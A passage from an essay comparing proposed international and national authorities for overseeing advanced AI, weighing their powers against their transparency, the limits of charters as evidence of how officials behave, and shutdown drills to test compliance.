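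One reader on the forum where Saunders posted the principles would have emphasized informing people more than formal authority. This reader expected existing mechanisms to prevent the worst problems if the public knew how capable the systems were, how developers decided that one was safe, and what they concluded. Another reader worried that anyone accountable to the whole public would end up following its lowest common denominator, and quoted a proposal for a small trusted group to examine decisions closely while everyone else could see how it did so. Saunders admitted that he might have been too idealistic, but still wanted developers to try to include more people.

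Saunders sees openness mainly as a way to get permission, while the first reader sees it as a way to raise the alarm. Raising the alarm may be enough with a company, because legislators and courts can respond, but it would be less useful against a controller that could overrule them. Getting permission also has a weakness, because people who approved a power when it was hypothetical might regret it once officials start to use it.

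### The plans compared

| Plan | What it could forbid | Who would see the evidence | What it would publish | Who could overrule it | How fast it could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic weapons and unlicensed dangerous work | Its own staff | No schedule | Left open, but no country could veto a punishment | Early warning if a country seized a plant |
| Risk prevention authority, 2014 | Anything that risks extinction | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Quick-response center |
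| Superintelligence treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | The US and China, plus countries they choose | Sensitive findings stay confidential | The US or China | Emergency limits at once, inspections within 24 hours |
| Amodei's US law, 2026 | Risky training and releases | Evaluators and the government | Risk reports | Congress and probably the courts | Waits of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
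| Body judging laboratories, 2026 | Nothing | Anyone, for the answers it judges | Answers, verdicts and reasons | Nobody, but laboratories can reply | First verdicts in eight weeks, then every six months |
| Open-source monitors, 2026 | Nothing | Anyone, for much of it | Early warnings | Not applicable | Not in real time |

Among these six plans, those that give their bodies the most power tend to promise the public the least information. This may be because powerful bodies have more dangerous secrets, or because the drafters were mostly thinking about how to catch violators. The 1946 and 2025 drafters also had to make their plans acceptable to governments that wanted to protect their own secrets.

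### From charter to conduct

A charter can show what its drafters wanted, but it is weak evidence of what officials would do. The Baruch Plan's authority was never created, so nobody knows whether it would have searched American plants as thoroughly as Soviet ones. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for most of their articles, but they acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can agree to such rules, not that the rules would work.

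Officials may also fail to use the powers they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over the bank but never used the strongest of them. Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They also warn that organizations sometimes adopt a procedure to look legitimate and then ignore it in practice.

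A charter's omissions may be more informative than its promises. Officials might break a rule that requires them to publish a report, but they are even less likely to publish an embarrassing one voluntarily. There are exceptions, such as the banks in New York's clearing house. Before the United States had a central bank, they examined members that were the subject of rumors and published the findings, although no law required it. They did this when doubts about one bank could hurt the rest, but a single global authority would have no fellow members to worry about its reputation.

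The founders could get better evidence by testing the charter before the controller received its full powers. They could have the outside court order a practice shutdown, see whether the controller obeyed, and repeat the drill every year at a time the court chose. This would show that the shutdown mechanism worked and that officials knew who was entitled to use it, but not that they would obey an order they badly wanted to refuse.
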